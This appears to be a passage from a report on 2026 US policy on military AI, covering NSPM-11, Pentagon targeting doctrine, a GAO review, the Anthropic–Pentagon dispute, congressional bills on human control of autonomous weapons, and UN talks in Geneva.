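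Distinction binds the United States as customary law. The US government also accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, though it does not accept every detail of the protocol's wording. The protocol's detailed rules cover attacks from ships on targets ashore, while combat between ships falls mainly under customary naval law. Distinction is still at issue when an anti-ship missile encounters a tanker where its operators expected a warship.

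### The Pentagon's plans for AI

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that committed it to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Under the strategy, officials must write contracts that let the Pentagon use AI products for any lawful purpose. Hegseth later announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare, meant to speed up the purchase of autonomous weapons, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

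On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated version appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum neither preserves nor abolishes the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It requires that AI systems respect the chain of command and be controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person on the loop could meet that requirement without approving any target beforehand.

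The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors moved ahead. Its National Security Presidential Memorandum on AI requires testing and keeps commanders accountable. EPIC, a privacy group, calls the memorandum's references to rights and civil liberties "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

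NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, also describes a revision to targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The new text contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates an action, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and opponents' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

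Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. The official's statement does not guarantee that the practice will continue.

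A GAO report of 14 October provides rare evidence on compliance. GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six principles for responsible AI that the department set out in 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also less binding than Directive 3000.09, because they come from a memorandum rather than a formal instruction.

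### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, whose language model Claude was part of Maven, wanted to keep its limits barring the military from using Claude to run fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

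The Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic in March 2026 after negotiations failed, according to *Slotkin introduces bill limiting Pentagon AI use* (2026), Qoshe's copy of a report in The Hill. The Pentagon also blacklisted the company, and by 1 October an appeals court had upheld that decision, as C4ISRNET reported.

NSPM-11 extended the Pentagon's position to other companies. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable or materially alter an AI system the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

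The government has a strong case on reliability in battle, because a supplier that could switch off the pairing software during an attack would be as dangerous a point of failure as a lone control node. The government also answers to voters, who can remove a president but not a company's directors. Anthropic's case is strongest if a language model inside a targeting chain does not count as a weapon system under Directive 3000.09. Nobody may then have to submit the model for senior review, and a limit in the supplier's contract may be one of the few formal checks on its use. However, the supplier may know little about the rest of the chain.

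### Bills in Congress

A contract that allows any lawful use leaves the limits to the law, and several members of Congress have tried to write them. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the Senate on 17 March. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), the bill would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization" and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons.

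The bill's wording on lethal force is looser than the press release's. Responsible Statecraft quotes the bill as banning killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". An officer who switches on a rule and watches the screen might meet that standard without authorising any particular shot. The defense secretary could also grant a short waiver, according to Modern Action, a site that helps people write to Congress.

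Slotkin told Pentagon nominees that they had "really no law" to guide them and that this was Congress's fault. According to Newswav, the Pentagon says it already respects the limits in her bill. If so, the bill would change little at first, but the Pentagon could no longer drop the limits by rewriting its own directive.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar language into its draft defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. Under the draft, commanders would keep "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) uses the same phrase to describe an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also essentially ban autonomous lethal force "without incorporation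 of appropriate levels of human judgment". Unless Congress defines "appropriate", the old argument over what it means will continue.

The committee's text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Reed-Coons bill would direct the Pentagon to use AI as fully as practicable, but operators would have to be able to monitor any deployed AI system, notice unintended behaviour and switch it off by hand, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026). Because that rule would cover software as well as weapons, it would avoid some of the trouble with separate products.

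A House bill proposed in July by two Democrats and a Republican is stricter about targets. For five years, it would require commanders to verify every AI-generated target with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt, which makes sense because its crews have so little time. The check might still have failed at Minab, because the outdated targeting database did not depend on AI and so could have counted as the second source. Such a rule would need to specify how recent and how independent that source must be.

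### The talks in Geneva

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts specific weapons, met in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped they would start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons that year. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations, and around 100 states wanted binding rules soon.

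Early on 21 November, after overnight talks, the parties agreed to work toward possible rules by 2028, without deciding whether they would be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the block on formal negotiations to Russia. Both accounts can be right, because the convention works by consensus and one objection is enough to block negotiations. Russia's procedural objections had also forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

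The United States has long argued that the existing law of war already governs these weapons. The Red Cross wants new binding rules to keep decisions about using force under human control. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the meeting, called the two-year mandate a "concrete result", while Human Rights Watch accused governments of putting the problem off.

Campaigners want a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, a description close to the definition in Directive 3000.09. Negotiators who adopt it will have to decide whether a satellite, two computer programs and a missile, each from a different supplier, count as one weapon.
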